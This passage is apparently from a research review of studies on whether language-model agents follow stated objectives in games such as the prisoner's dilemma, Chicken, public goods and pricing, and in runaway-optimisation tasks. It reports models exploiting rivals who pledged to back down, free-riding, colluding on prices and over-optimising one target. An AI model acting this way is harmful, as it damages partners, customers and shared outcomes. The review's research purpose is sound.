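A strong dislike of being ahead would explain this, but concern for the total would not. In the first version, exploiting a cooperator gives the exploiter 90 points and the other player 10, while mutual cooperation gives each player 45. An agent that maximised the total would therefore exploit, for 100 points rather than 90. Lu and colleagues fitted a formula with terms for envy and guilt to GPT-4o's choices. In the fitted formula, each point of lead over the other player lowered the value of an outcome by 0.61 points, compared with 0.24 for people. By that figure, exploiting is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41 points, less than the 45 from cooperating.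 But the researchers regard the formula as a summary of behaviour, and GPT-4o may just have followed a rule of cooperating whenever it could.

The models' behavior depended more on which model was used than on the objective in the prompt. GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates and still did not adjust properly to the payoffs when the prompt described it as purely self-interested. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated on the same tasks, even without that description.

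In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of rewards. The prompt told each model to minimise its own total penalty. The researchers multiplied every penalty by a single factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This should have had no effect on a player that cares only about penalties, because the best choice stays the same, as it would if the amounts were switched from dollars to cents.

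Each prompt also contained the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns show how many percentage points more a model cooperated with the first line than with the second.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across scales | Effect of "cooperative", all penalties 1 or less | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
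| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation varied with the scale of the penalties by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size.

A sensible agent could respond to the size of the penalties if it also cared about something that stayed fixed, such as living up to the word "cooperative". If it valued each act of cooperation as much as avoiding 3 penalty points, it would cooperate when exploiting its partner saved it only 0.02 points and defect when exploiting saved it 2,000. Its cooperation would therefore fall as the penalties grew. Qwen's cooperation fell slightly, but Grok's and GPT's rose.

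The word "selfish" may have had its odd effect because models misread the game. The cooperative option always carried the larger penalty, 10 instead of 6 or 2 instead of 0, so a selfish model that mistook penalties for rewards would choose it. The Chinese and Arabic prompts made this mistake easier because they listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. Misreading alone doesn't explain why the scale mattered, and Han and colleagues can't tell whether models reacted to the size of the numbers or to how they were written.

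The two studies changed different things about the payoffs, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Lu and colleagues changed the cost of cooperating relative to its benefits, and GPT-4o barely responded, although this change should affect behaviour. The models tested by Han and colleagues did respond when only the units changed, which should make no difference. Lu and colleagues also raised the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 and saw no effect, but the numbers in the game stayed the same. The studies also used different models and numbers of rounds. Neither result suggests that the models were following the incentives in the game.

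### High-stakes stories without a set goal

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each built on one of six simple games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The text describes building them while the rival holds back as "my best outcome" and holding back alone as the worst case. These rankings make the scenario a prisoner's dilemma.

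Each model played both sides. The table shows how often its two choices produced the highest total payoff, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation. In Chicken, each side wants the other to back down, but if neither does, both get their worst outcome.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% | 87% |
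| GPT-4o | 79% | 88% | 72% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 71% | 79% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% | 61% |

More capable models did not reliably do better. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, cooperated far more often than Gemini 3 Pro.

The minister's own ranking of the outcomes favours building the weapons, so Grok chose what was best for the minister, while Opus gave that up for the sake of both states. Neither model was told whose outcomes to count, so a low score here doesn't mean that a model disobeyed. The scores mostly show whose outcomes a model counts by default.

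The way the games were presented also affected what models chose. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, models chose the outcome with the highest total payoff less often, by 10.6 percentage points on average in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs, models played the prisoner's dilemma equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91% of the time.

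This complicates the best evidence that newer models do follow a stated goal. In the study by Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in single-round games when told to maximise their own points. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, they cooperated 59% and 75% of the time. The instruction may explain the difference, but the single-round games were also abstract, and payoffs presented without a story seem to push most models towards defection. Running the same story with and without the instruction would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the missing story.

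Models did respond to incentives in one case, with bad results. In some versions of Chicken, the other side agreed in a message or contract to back down. Models often pressed ahead, which is the best reply to a rival that will back down. Because both sides reasoned this way, disasters rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary language models in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6.

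When all seven players share a pot, each token returns only 1.6/7, or 0.23, to the player who contributed it, so a selfish player keeps everything. Each round, players could choose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without this option. The researchers calculate that each player earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if nobody contributes.

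The table shows the average contribution, the rate of free-riding (which the researchers define as contributing 5 tokens or fewer), and the average earnings per round.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
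| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The prompts explained the rules but gave no goal, so free-riding was again the models' default behavior, not a failure to follow instructions. It also served the players' own interests poorly, because they were all copies of one model and tended to free-ride together. More reasoning did not steadily increase free-riding. At high effort, o3-mini free-rode more than at lower settings, but it also made large contributions more often.

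It is less clear whether later reasoning models still free-ride in this game. The prisoner's dilemma stories give partial and mixed evidence. Cobben and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5, which cooperated in 98% of those stories, and of DeepSeek V3.2, which cooperated in 8%. Reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model selfish.

The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Across four models, arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points more common when the outcome was worse than the best available, while arguments about both sides' total welfare were 21 points more common when the best outcome was reached. This is only a correlation, and a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice.

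### Drifting away from a target

A model can also start by following its objective and stop later. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks:

- harvest a renewable stock steadily without running it down
- keep one quantity near a target while random events push it up and down
- keep two such quantities near their targets
- divide up to 10 units a step between two stores, where each extra unit earns less the more a store already holds

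Each model was run ten times on each task, for 100 steps each time. At every step it received the current quantities, a separate reward for each aim and the full history of the run, and it returned one or two whole numbers.

Both models mostly succeeded with a single quantity. They did worse at harvesting, where Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units while the stock was at its maximum of 20. The task's regrowth formula would have let it take 5 at every step without reducing the stock.

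The most dramatic failures came when the model had to keep two quantities on target. It could raise each by consuming a resource but lower it only by waiting. It earned 1 point per unit consumed and, once a quantity was more than 10 units off target, lost 10 points for every unit of the gap.

In one run, GPT-4o mini began well but then consumed too much for the second quantity. From step 31, it increased the amount it consumed by 5 at almost every step, until it was consuming 325 units per step. The quantity ended 10,978 above its target. The penalty in the last step alone was nearly 110,000 points, while consuming 325 units earned only 325 points. The model still kept the first quantity within 6 of its target over the last five steps.

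In the fourth task, Haiku had brought the two stores nearly level by step 7, at 149 and 151 units. It soon began putting all 10 units into the first store at each step, and continued until the end, when the stores held 1,076 and 154. By then, 10 more units would have earned 6.3 points in the second store, compared with 0.9 in the first. Adding a sentence to the prompt about the benefit of balance helped noticeably, but some runs still failed.

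Pihlakas and Kuriakose illustrate these patterns but do not count how often each occurred, and some runs succeeded to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models that started to run away usually did not recover. A short test can miss such a failure. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both quantities well for 41 steps before it began to overfeed one of them.

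The models may have been copying their own recent answers instead of checking the target. Researchers could test this by showing a model only the current state, since the tasks don't require memory of earlier steps. The models may also have fallen back on maximising because their training rewarded weighted sums of several aims, which often favour extremes. Both models are small and date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

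### Training a model on the objective

If prompts are unreliable, designers can try to build the objective in by further training. Tennant and colleagues (2024) explored fine-tuning language models towards cooperative, moral behaviour, and Lu and colleagues built on that work. They made two versions of GPT-4o, one self-interested and one moral, using these formulas:

self-interested score = expected own points

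moral score = (1 − κ) × expected own points + κ × own points if the other player used the same strategy

The weight κ (kappa) was 0.5. The researchers calculated expected points by assuming that the other player cooperates as often as people had, which was 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection.

Suppose a player gets 90 for exploiting a cooperator, 81 for mutual cooperation, 38 for mutual defection and 34 for being exploited. A self-interested first player expects the second player to cooperate 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% of the time after defection. It therefore cooperates, because its expected payoff is 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting. As second player, it exploits anyone who cooperates. If both players used this strategy, they would average (90 + 34)/2 = 62 over the two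 roles, compared with 81 if both returned cooperation. That difference is large enough to make the moral agent return cooperation.

Each version of GPT-4o trained on 400 problems of this kind, with worked reasoning and answers. All the problems came from the sequential prisoner's dilemma, so behavior in two other games could show whether the objective carried over. In the trust game, one player can invest points, which then grow, and the other player either returns a share or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other player refuses, each gets 10.

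| Decision | A self-interested player | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return cooperation (the training game) | never | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Return a share in the trust game | never | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accept 15 points in the ultimatum game | always | 54% | 0% | 2% |

Training worked well in the game the models had practised. The moral version also responded to payoffs in a way the original had not. In one game, exploiting a cooperator pays 90, mutual cooperation 45, mutual defection 15 and being exploited 10. The formula favours exploiting there, because an exploiter and a cooperator average 50, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. The moral version returned cooperation only 32% of the time in that game and always in the other five. It did not follow the formula perfectly, since the formula also favours exploiting in one of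 those five, where mutual cooperation pays 55, mutual defection pays 20 and the other payoffs are the same.

The self-interested objective carried over poorly to the trust and ultimatum games. Keeping the money in the trust game is much like exploiting a cooperator, yet the self-interested version returned a share more than half the time. In the ultimatum game, it refused 15 points even though refusing left it with 10, so training had made it less self-interested on this decision. The moral version should also have accepted, since Lu and colleagues say that an agent following the moral formula accepts any offer.

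Even in the training game, the self-interested version always cooperated when it moved first, although its stated expectations implied that it would earn more by defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training examples contained too many problems where cooperating first was the right answer. If so, the model partly learned a habit of cooperating first instead of the objective used to generate the examples.

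The three models also set prices in a market with two firms, under one prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion and another that emphasised competition. Under the collusion prompt, all three charged more than the competitive price, with the original GPT-4o charging the most and the moral version the least. Under the competition prompt, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged less. Changing the prompt affected the moral version's prices least, so training made it less dependent on wording.

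The moral version's low prices are harder to explain by its formula. The formula judges a price by what the firm would earn if its rival charged the same, and it ignores customers, so it should favour the monopoly price. Training may instead have taught the model a looser idea of moral behaviour that happened to benefit customers.
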